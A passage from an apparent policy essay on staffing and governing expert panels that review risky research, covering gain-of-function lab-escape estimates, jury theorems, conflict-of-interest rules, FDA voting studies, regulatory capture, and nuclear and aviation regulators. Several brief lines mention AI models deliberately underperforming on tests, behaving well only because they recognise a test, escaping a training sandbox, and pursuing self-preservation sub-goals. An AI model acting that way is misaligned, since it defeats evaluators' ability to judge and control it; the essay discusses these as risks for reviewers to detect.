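| Uncertain evidence | What does a decade without accidents say about the next one? | What do tests on a small model say about a larger one? |

The disciplines required for the ITPRB cover most of the middle column. Containment depends on people as well as equipment, so it is easy to define too narrowly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) objects that Ron Fouchier's account of his safety precautions deals mostly with mechanical systems, although human error causes a high share of laboratory incidents. A panel with a ventilation engineer but nobody who studies how trained people make mistakes could miss the most likely route of escape.

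A panel's knowledge of the public should include the public's values. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics paper commissioned by NIH, Selgelid (2016) argues that decisions should reflect how citizens weigh benefits against harms and how much risk they are willing to accept. Virologists have no special authority on either question. Panels can learn about these values through surveys and consultation, or by including lay members.

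### The AI skills and who has them

Reviewing a training plan takes several technical skills. Someone has to understand training, particularly reinforcement learning, well enough to predict what behaviour the rewards will encourage. Someone has to know how to evaluate capabilities, including how to notice when a test is too easy or a model has performed below its ability. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Security engineers can judge the sandbox and the protection of the weights. Specialists in areas of possible misuse, such as virology or chemical weapons, can say whether a model's answers would really help a criminal.

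Security engineers and virologists work in many places, and a virologist from a pathogen panel could advise on an AI model too. Experience of frontier training is much scarcer outside a few companies, and nobody seems to have published a count of the people who have it. Figures for safety research give only a rough idea of how many there might be. About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, perhaps twice as many as in 2022, and about 500 more worked on non-technical questions. Many others contribute from outside dedicated organisations. In one collection of 954 frontier safety papers from 2026, only 150 involved a specialised safety organisation or funder. That count is uncertain because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the field has no clear boundaries.

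People who are good at building AI may know little about its hazards. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 answers. Of those who replied, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the basic AI safety idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who worked on safety knew such ideas better but were slightly less familiar with machine learning methods.

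The response rate was 10%, so these percentages may not be representative of the whole field. Field also ran the survey before the incidents of 2026 made some of the ideas better known, and recognising a term is a crude measure of whether someone could spot the danger in a plan. Even so, the gap between the two groups is a reason to include both on a panel.

### Can only practitioners review frontier work?

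The case for leaving review to practitioners has three premises.

1. A review is worth having only if the reviewers can find the serious flaws in a plan.
2. Finding them takes knowledge of frontier work.
3. People gain that knowledge only by doing the work.
4. Therefore only practitioners can review it.

The first premise is roughly right, although a review that catches half of the serious flaws is still useful. The second is true of only some flaws. A subtle error in a reward may be visible only to people who have seen a similar one ruin a training run, but a security engineer could find a hole in the sandbox without knowing how the model learns.

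The best-known objection to the third premise comes from the sociologists Collins and Evans, who in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with those who do. According to a book review in American Scientist, the model case is Collins himself, who spent so long studying physicists who search for gravitational waves that he could pass for an expert in conversation, though he could not do the experiments or work through the mathematics.

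A reviewer mainly has to ask good questions and recognise a poor answer, and interactional expertise may be enough for that. But Collins acquired his over years of contact with the physicists, and someone who reads a file for two weeks won't acquire it. The objection is therefore stronger for a standing panel that sees many plans than for one convened for a single case. Finding a mistake in code is also harder than passing for an expert in conversation.

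Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that a panel needs some practitioners. Its members can divide the work, so no one member has to be able to find every flaw.

### One accident record, two very different estimates

A dispute about bird flu research tests what practitioners and outsiders can each contribute. American laboratories licensed to handle especially dangerous microbes reported four staff infections at containment level 3 between 2004 and 2010, over about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year, probably an underestimate because the laboratory-years include laboratories at other containment levels. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic, and got a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of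 a pandemic for each year that one laboratory worked on a transmissible flu virus. Their expected toll, as corrected in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015), was between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same record and adjusted it for his laboratory in Rotterdam. None of the four infections involved a virus, so he took the rate of viral infection to be below one per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs, by about three for vaccination, and by five for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. With ten people using the laboratory, he expected less than one infection in a million years. He then divided the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on by 100 because vaccinated and treated people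 shed less of it, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because viruses adapted to ferrets should spread less well in people. He concluded that an infection with onward spread would occur less than once in 33 billion years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is about three million times Fouchier's, even though he counted any onward spread and they counted only pandemics.

Fouchier knew things that are not in the national record, such as how the cabinets worked and how strongly his staff had responded to the vaccine. But he had no measurement to support the factor of ten, and wrote that the true size of the improvement was unknown. He also multiplied the factors, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A worker who hides an accident will get neither the drug nor the quarantine, so one lapse can defeat several safeguards.

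*Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) makes a statistical argument that required no experience with ferrets. If no infections occur in *n* laboratory-years, the true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to 3/*n*, because a rate of 3/*n* would still leave about a 5% chance of seeing none. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is about 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that laboratories in several other countries had reported accidental infections and that many infections go unreported.

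Lynn Klotz, another critic, made a similar comparison in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015), between Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million a year and a rate of two in a thousand from the national record. Fouchier answered in his *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had not justified any particular adjustment for the safety measures in Rotterdam. The objection is fair because a national average is a poor guide to an unusual laboratory. A panel would need Fouchier or someone like him to describe the precautions, and a statistician to assess the evidence for how much they reduced the risk.

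Other estimates also vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, put the yearly chance of an accident in this research in the United States causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) considers ten laboratories working for ten years. At 0.2% per laboratory per year, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. Its worst case, a 27% chance of a pandemic, uses a much higher escape rate from an official study of a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas.

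The first official study of the Kansas laboratory found a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years. A revised study put the chance of escape at 0.11%. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* called the revision "a substantial improvement" in method. But its committee, as Klotz and Sylvester quote it, also found that the low figure depended on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". Reviewers who checked only whether the analysts had used standard methods would have missed this.

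### When nine reviewers beat one

Because experts disagree so widely, relying on any one of them is risky. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed when a majority will do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to reach the correct majority, and that chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

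Take nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least five of them are:

P = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.901

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* reviewers out of nine. Suppose the nine share one judgment in half of all cases, which is right 70% of the time, and judge independently in the other half. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 0.901 + 0.5 × 0.70, or about 80%, of cases. If they always share one judgment, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

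| Reviewers, each right 70% of the time | Always independent | One common judgment in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

Five independent reviewers therefore do better than nine who share a judgment half the time, and seven independent reviewers, with 87% accuracy, do better than any number of reviewers who do.

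### Panels trained in the same few laboratories

A secret ballot stops reviewers from copying one another but does not make their judgments independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the things that lead voters to the same mistakes. Nine reviewers who used to work at the same two or three AI companies may have learned the same tests and reasons for trusting them. If they also all read the same file that the developer compiled, an omission from it will mislead all nine.

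In Field's survey, for example, most of the roughly ten safety researchers came through one fellowship in Cambridge. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, the safety researchers gave an average of 1.3 to the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while academics gave it 2.9. The safety researchers may well be right, but their agreement would be better evidence if they had reached it independently. When a panel already has four members from one company, a slightly less experienced fifth member from elsewhere may improve its decisions more than another person from that company would.

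Independence doesn't help reviewers who are usually wrong. If nine independent reviewers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time. Good reviewers can be right less than half the time on a particular kind of case, such as when a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. In a version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for misleading evidence, larger groups are still more accurate, but even an enormous group will sometimes be wrong.

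Differences in ability also matter. If one specialist is right 90% of the time and eight colleagues are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of all nine is right only about 80% of the time. If the panel could identify the specialist, it would do better to defer to her on her own subject.

A majority vote can also miss a fatal flaw that one reviewer has found. Suppose each of nine reviewers has an independent 20% chance of noticing the flaw. There is an 87% chance (1 − 0.8⁹) that at least one notices, but a majority will almost never notice unless somebody tells the others. Members should therefore write down their objections separately, before discussion makes their views more alike, and then read one another's objections before voting.

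The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, such as whether a virus will spread between ferrets. Whether a possible vaccine justifies a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic depends partly on values, and many philosophers doubt that such questions have a correct answer in the same sense. If a large majority of experts agree about the vaccine, a minister may learn mainly what experts prefer.

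### Expert disagreement about AI

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no accident record to start from, not even a disputed one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates from well-known people. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the probability at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25%. These guesses don't come from a representative sample of the field. In a much larger survey by AI Impacts, which Field cites, about 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

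Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, thinks others overstate the risks and wants advanced AI sooner. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own and puts more weight on precaution. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Not knowing these concepts may make people complacent, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about safety, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two explanations.

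A panel reviewing a training plan can ask each member for the probability of something that can be checked within months, such as whether the model will get out of its sandbox during training. Members from the two clusters may disagree less about that than about the fate of humanity, which the panel does not have to settle. If they disagree just as much, some members' forecasts will prove less accurate than others. The 70% accuracy of the nine reviewers above is an assumption, and a panel that recorded its members' forecasts could begin to replace it with a measured figure.

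## Conflict of interest: which ties disqualify a reviewer

Governments looking for advisers and companies looking for consultants often want the same specialists, which *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) calls the "shared pool" dilemma. Staff and former advisers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described much the same problem to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) when discussing the committees that advise the agency on medical products. Excluding everyone with a tie might leave a panel with nobody who understands the work, but admitting everyone could let members approve their own projects.

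### Four kinds of tie

Financial conflicts are the easiest to recognise, such as when a reviewer owns shares in the applicant's company, earns consulting fees from it or holds a patent on the method. An employment conflict arises when the reviewer's employer stands to gain or lose, even if the reviewer's salary stays the same. In a career conflict, the reviewer's professional standing is at stake. For example, a scientist who has spent twenty years on a technique would lose influence if reviewers decided it was too dangerous to use. An intellectual conflict is a prior commitment to a conclusion. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on FDA's committees, calls this "intellectual bias" and treats it separately from financial conflicts.

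A conflict of interest is "a condition rather than a behavior", according to *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), a study that FDA commissioned. The behaviour is bias, and a reviewer can look biased without having any stake, for instance when the applicant is a former business partner. Rules about appearances exist mainly to protect public confidence in the panel, but people who want to get rid of a reviewer can exploit them by trying to make that reviewer look partial.

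### The federal rule

The basic American rule, 18 U.S.C. 208, is a criminal law about the financial interests of federal employees. It also covers "special government employees", who work for the government for up to 130 days a year. According to NIH's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Training* (2025), most outside members of the agency's advisory councils and boards are special government employees.

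FDA's *Webinar on Expanded Access* (2010) explains that the law bars members from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they knowingly have a financial interest. The law also counts the interests of a member's spouse, minor children, business partners and employer, of any organisation the member helps to run, and of anyone with whom the member is negotiating a job. A professor therefore has an interest in a grant to her university even if she has nothing to do with the project. FDA then asks whether the meeting would affect that interest directly and predictably.

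A separate regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers the appearance of bias. It applies, for example, when a party to the case is a close relative, a client from the past year or an organisation in which the member is active, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the member's impartiality. The agency can still let the member take part if it decides that the government's need for the member outweighs the concern.

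Both rules are mainly about money and personal relationships, so they mostly do not cover a reviewer's stake in a scientific reputation or a belief. They also do not cover a professor who sits on her university's biosafety committee, because she is not working for the government.

### A virologist, a rival and a campaigner

Suppose a federal panel is reviewing a plan to find out which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread among mammals. Three people are candidates to join the panel.

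The virologist uses the same method, and her laboratory depends on grants for it. Section 208 would probably not disqualify her unless she or her university had a part in this project, because one refusal would not directly end her own funding, though it could set a precedent that later did. Her conflict mainly concerns her career, and it gives her a strong reason to approve. It would recur in every case involving the method.

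The rival runs a competing laboratory and would gain from a refusal. Section 208 may well cover him if he has applied for the same limited funding. It probably doesn't if he only hopes to publish first, though his motive could be just as strong. People who worry about lenient reviewers can easily overlook his conflict, because it would make him too strict. The conflict is also likely to end with this case.

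The campaigner has publicly called for a ban on all such experiments, but she gains nothing from a refusal. If she works for a campaign group, the law attributes the group's financial interests to her, but such groups seldom have money at stake in a single experiment. However, she seems to have already answered the question that the panel is supposed to decide case by case. The same may be true of a virologist who has written articles defending the method, and excluding only the campaigner would bias the panel towards approval. A fairer test is to ask every candidate what evidence would change their vote and exclude those who cannot think of any.

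NIH's training document describes another option, in which some committee members serve as representatives and present an outside group's view instead of their own independent judgment. The campaigner could take such a seat, ideally alongside somebody who represents the researchers. Federal law also requires an advisory committee to be fairly balanced in its points of view.

### From disclosure to exclusion

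The mildest remedy is disclosure, which leaves the reviewer in place and lets others take the tie into account. It works only if the details disclosed are useful. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a 2006 article discussed below, examined a 2002 FDA rule that required committee members to reveal whether a conflict involved the drug's maker or a competitor, but didn't require them to name the competitor. The share of disclosures of competitor ties that named the competitor fell from 54% before the rule to 1% afterwards.

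Recusal removes a reviewer from a particular case while keeping them on the panel. This would suit the rival, but the virologist would have to withdraw whenever her method came up, which might be most of the time on a panel for dangerous flu research.

A waiver lets a reviewer take part despite a disqualifying conflict. Under section 208, an agency can grant one to an outside adviser if the need for that person's services outweighs the potential conflict. FDA has also granted limited waivers, which allow a member to join the discussion but not to vote. With a limited waiver, the virologist could explain the method to her colleagues, who would then decide without her.

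Divestment means selling shares, such as those in an AI company, or giving up a consultancy. It ends a financial conflict, but not one that comes from a reviewer's reputation or convictions. Exclusion from the panel is the most severe remedy and makes sense for people whose conflict would arise in nearly every case, though the panel can still call them as witnesses.

### Votes on drug committees

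The best evidence on whether ties change votes comes from FDA's drug advisory committees. Members vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe and effective, and the agency then decides. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It compared members who had financial ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, with members who had no ties to any affected company.

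She reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with ties votes for the sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The odds are the chance that a member votes for the sponsor divided by the chance that the member does not. The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean if a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a favourable vote |
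|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Chance could easily explain the small difference for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors (*p* = 0.48), but it is a less likely explanation for the results for members with ties only to the sponsor (*p* = 0.03 for any tie and 0.005 for advisory boards). According to The Milbank Quarterly's press release for *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), members who owned a stake only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were also more likely to vote in its favour. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties.

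A rule based on this study would treat an exclusive tie as more serious than several competing ones. That seems sensible, but the estimates of 1.16 and 1.49 are not far apart, and the study does not show that several ties are harmless. It also cannot show that the money caused the votes. Companies probably invite people who already like their products onto their advisory boards, so some of these members might have voted the same way without being paid.

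An earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association, covers 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of them, but recusals occurred in only about 1% of appearances. For 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, the researchers recounted the votes without anyone who had any conflict. This made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it did not change the majority at any of the 76.

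The article also describes a 2005 meeting, outside the study period, about the risks of three painkillers (COX-2 inhibitors). Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

These findings are compatible, because a few biased votes can change the outcome only when the rest of the committee is closely divided. Of the 76 votes in the main study, 34 were unanimous. A pathogen panel that reviewed only hard cases would probably split more often. Recounting votes does not measure any influence that a member with a conflict had on colleagues during the discussion.

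The researchers also found that members with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely than those without to vote for the drug under review, although self-interest should have favoured voting against it. They suggest that a tie to any company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry.

Two law and finance scholars, James Cooper and Joseph Golec, are more doubtful that money matters much. They compared committee votes with FDA's own decisions, as Gaffney (2015) reports in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*. Committees whose conflicts favoured the drug recommended approval 80% of the time, against 69% for committees with no conflicts. But FDA approved 90% of the drugs reviewed by the first group and 71% of those reviewed by the second, so the first group may have reviewed better drugs. However, FDA had heard the committees'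 advice before deciding, so its decisions are an imperfect standard for judging their votes.

A later article, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019), found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. A working version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reports that a member's level of expertise and links to advocacy groups influenced votes more than money did. This is a reason to take the campaigner's commitments as seriously as a consultant's fees. None of these studies measured career conflicts like the virologist's, which are likely to be the most common kind on a pathogen panel.

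### What happened when the rules became stricter

In 2007 Congress limited how many conflict-of-interest waivers FDA could grant to committee members. In a study finished the month the limit took effect, Ackerley and colleagues scored 124 members at 16 meetings on an index of publications, citations and years of experience. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and those without averaged 0.31, but larger financial interests were not associated with greater expertise.

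Ackerley and colleagues also looked for replacements for 17 members with waivers. They found 70 people with comparable scores but did not ask any of them whether they would serve, and judged that many would need waivers too. They concluded that the prospect of a panel without conflicts was "speculative". Several public interest groups reanalysed the study and told the agency that it could easily find qualified people without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007).

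FDA soon came close to doing so. It had granted waivers to 15.3% of participants in the 2007 financial year. The new law would have allowed waivers for 13.8% in 2009, but the agency granted them to only 1.8%. The groups were therefore right that FDA could fill most seats with people who needed no waiver. But Pink Sheet's *Conflict Over Conflicts*, a trade press report from about five years after the change, says that recruitment had always been difficult and had become harder under the stricter rules. FDA had made progress in filling vacancies but was still missing its targets, especially for the drug committees. Congress later relaxed the rules.

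Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members also fell sharply after the law, as new people took the seats. Votes for approval rose, whereas reformers worried about industry money would have expected them to fall. One possible explanation is that less expert members found it harder to challenge a company's data.

The stricter rules also did little about indirect ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) studied the lay members at 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had received money from the sponsor itself. FDA treats such a tie as a matter of appearance, not a conflict that requires recusal, and can authorise the member to take part. It publishes its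 ordinary waivers but has never published these authorisations. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes, but a pathogen or AI panel that adds members of the public should check who funds the groups they belong to.

### The Risky Research Review Act

The *Risky Research Review Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, shows what a fairly complete set of conflict rules might look like. It would create a separate board for federal funding of high-risk life science research, whose majority votes would bind the funding agencies. The president would appoint nine members to four-year terms: an executive director who chairs the board, five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. The bill would also limit the president's power to remove them.

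Nobody could join the board within three years of being a federal employee. The rule keeps out officials who might defend their former agency's grants, but also recent government biosafety inspectors. It might also keep out scientists who had only served on a federal advisory committee, since most committee members count as special government employees.

No more than four of the nine members at a time could be current or former employees or subcontractors of the departments of defence, energy or homeland security, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, or NIAID. People with those ties could therefore never form a majority. But a university scientist with an NIAID grant is not normally an employee or subcontractor of NIAID, so all five life scientists could depend on its grants without counting toward the limit.

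Members would have to disclose whether they had ever taken part in high-risk research, which the bill treats as a "potential conflict of interest". The head of the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, would then review the case. If that official found an actual conflict, the board would have to address it, for instance through the member's recusal or removal. The rule for the executive director is stricter and excludes anyone who has taken part in federally funded high-risk research in the previous three years.

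The board would write its other criteria for conflicts in consultation with the ethics office, and would have 180 days from enactment to do so. The president would have to appoint most members within 30 days, so the first members would help write the rules for judging their own ties.

Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024), in *A Risky Review of Research*, object that the conflict rules could exclude scientists with experience of high-risk research and leave a board without the knowledge to weigh risks and benefits. Koblentz is a biodefence scholar, and the other two are biosafety professionals. They were writing about the version of the bill that a Senate committee had approved by eight votes to one that year.

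The present text partly answers them by making past research a reason for scrutiny rather than an automatic bar. Members could also keep outside jobs with the ethics office's approval, so a working scientist could serve without giving up her laboratory. The board could set up panels of outside experts, but panelists could not advise on a matter in which they had even a "perceived" conflict, which seems stricter than the rule for voting members. If the board's only virologist recused herself, the board might therefore have trouble consulting another.

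The bill would also subject the virologist to stricter checks than the campaigner. The virologist would have to declare her past work and wait for a ruling on it, while the campaigner's public commitments would be covered only by the general requirement that members be impartial. A more even rule would require both to declare their positions, and the virologist to withdraw only from cases involving her own method, collaborators or competitors. If such cases made up most of the board's work, she would be more useful as a witness than as a member.

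U.S. Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters sponsor the current bill. It has been before the full Senate since September 2025, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

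## Capture: licensing regulators and politically appointed panels

Unlike a conflict of interest, which affects individual members, capture affects a review body as a whole. A board with one badly conflicted member may still decide well because the others can outvote him.

A regulator that honestly agrees with an industry can look captured, and a high approval rate is as hard to interpret for a reactor regulator as for a biosafety committee. The industry profits whether approval comes from agreement or capture, so an outsider has to find out why the regulator approved.

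### Stigler's argument

The best-known theory of capture comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago.

1. The state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can use these powers to become richer.
2. Firms often prefer rules that keep out rivals to cash, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer.
3. A few firms gain a lot from such rules, while millions of customers each lose a little. It does not pay any one customer to learn about the loss, let alone to fight it.
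4. Politicians need votes and money, and the firms can supply both.
5. Therefore industries usually get the regulation they want, and regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit.

One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines and had not let any new long-distance carrier start since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. His evidence on licensed occupations was weaker. He expected large and urban occupations to win licensing laws sooner, but more than half of the effects he estimated were not statistically significant.

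Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A fiftieth-anniversary critique in ProMarket, an online publication of the research centre named after him, calls his claim about whom regulation serves "as a rule" a clear overstatement. The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder version of the claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that rules can improve health or safety on balance, but notes that large firms can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones. Proving that a drug is safe and effective, for example, is expensive for every company and hardest for a small one.

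Stigler advised changing what commissioners are rewarded for instead of lecturing them. New commissioners will behave like the old ones if their careers depend on the industry's support.

### Shared outlook and borrowed information

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three ways regulators can be influenced without bribes or job offers. They tend to trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, Swiss officer trainees who had been randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than others. Regulators and bankers have far more in common than a random assignment, since many people work in both regulation and banking during their careers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered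 as lobbyists.

Kwak recounts a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man worked for the government agency that supervised the bank, but he replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Dependence on the industry's information can have a similar effect, even when officials are diligent and honest. An agency may have no other source for the facts, or too few staff to question what it receives. Kwak also cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who describes companies sending regulators huge quantities of complex material, which American law requires the regulators to consider.

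Kwak admits that cultural capture is hard to prove, because an official's belief always has several possible explanations. He fully concedes this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) and notes that data on whose children go to school together are scarce. The experiments show that group loyalty and status affect behaviour in general, but not how much they affected any particular rule.

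### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They define it as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
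- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Evidence that firms benefited does not meet this standard, because almost any rule makes somebody better off. In an 1892 letter that scholars have quoted for decades, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, because it would come to see things as the railways did. The letter also falls short of the standard, since it does not show that Olney's prediction came true. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to full proof, but even there they find the evidence of the airlines' own role incomplete.

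The hardest part of identifying capture is defining the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that investigators could start from the statute's purpose. This is more workable than asking what is best for everyone, but it does not help where the statute itself was written to please an industry.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two kinds of capture. In the kind Stigler worried about, firms use regulation to shut out competitors. In "corrosive" capture, firms get officials to weaken the rules or stop enforcing them. A safety regulator is more likely to fail in this second way, and abolishing it would then give the industry what it wanted. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from some undue influence but still does more good than harm.

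Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, which requires showing intent, suits a scholar judging whether capture occurred. Someone designing a review body has reason to act on weaker evidence, because the body may approve years of dangerous work before anyone can prove capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may cause them to miss real cases.

### Nuclear power: separating the promoter from the regulator

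Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power in the United States and decided whether reactors were safe, so officials who wanted the industry to grow were also judging its plants. Congress abolished the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975, and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners with five-year terms. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. A group of outside specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examines applications to build and run power reactors. The commission appoints the committee's members and may reject their advice, but their reports are public, so outsiders can see when the commission overrules them.

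Fees create much less risk of capture when the companies paying them cannot choose their reviewer. Licence holders pay most of the NRC's costs, but Congress sets the agency's budget, and a reactor owner cannot move to a cheaper or more lenient regulator. American banks could do so before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Kwak describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, seems to have tried to attract them by promising lax regulation. It even let one bank, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital so that its finances looked stronger.

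Critics of the NRC have more often accused it of excessive caution. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to reform the agency, faulting it for approving so few commercial reactors in recent decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The order set deadlines of at most 18 months for decisions on new reactors and directed the NRC to cut the safeguards committee to the minimum the law requires and focus the committee's reviews on new or noteworthy issues.

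On 13 June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Senate had confirmed Hanson the year before for a further term ending in 2029, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats pointed out in *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The e-mail to Hanson gave no reason, but a White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025).

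Supporters of nuclear power criticised the dismissal, which does not fit the explanation that the industry had captured its regulator. The American Nuclear Society (2025), which represents the profession, objected that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors. The Breakthrough Institute (2025), which favours nuclear power, said the dismissal raised serious questions about the administration's strategy. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic of the industry, also objected, calling the dismissal an attack on the agency's independence in *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025).

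The pressure came from the president, although companies that want quick licences may still benefit. The 1974 reform had left the president's power to choose commissioners in place. Separating promotion from regulation protects reviewers from colleagues who promote reactors, but offers little protection from a head of government who wants more of them.

### Aviation: Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

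The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to make many of the findings on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft in detail, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Several inquiries examined how the FAA came to certify the aircraft.

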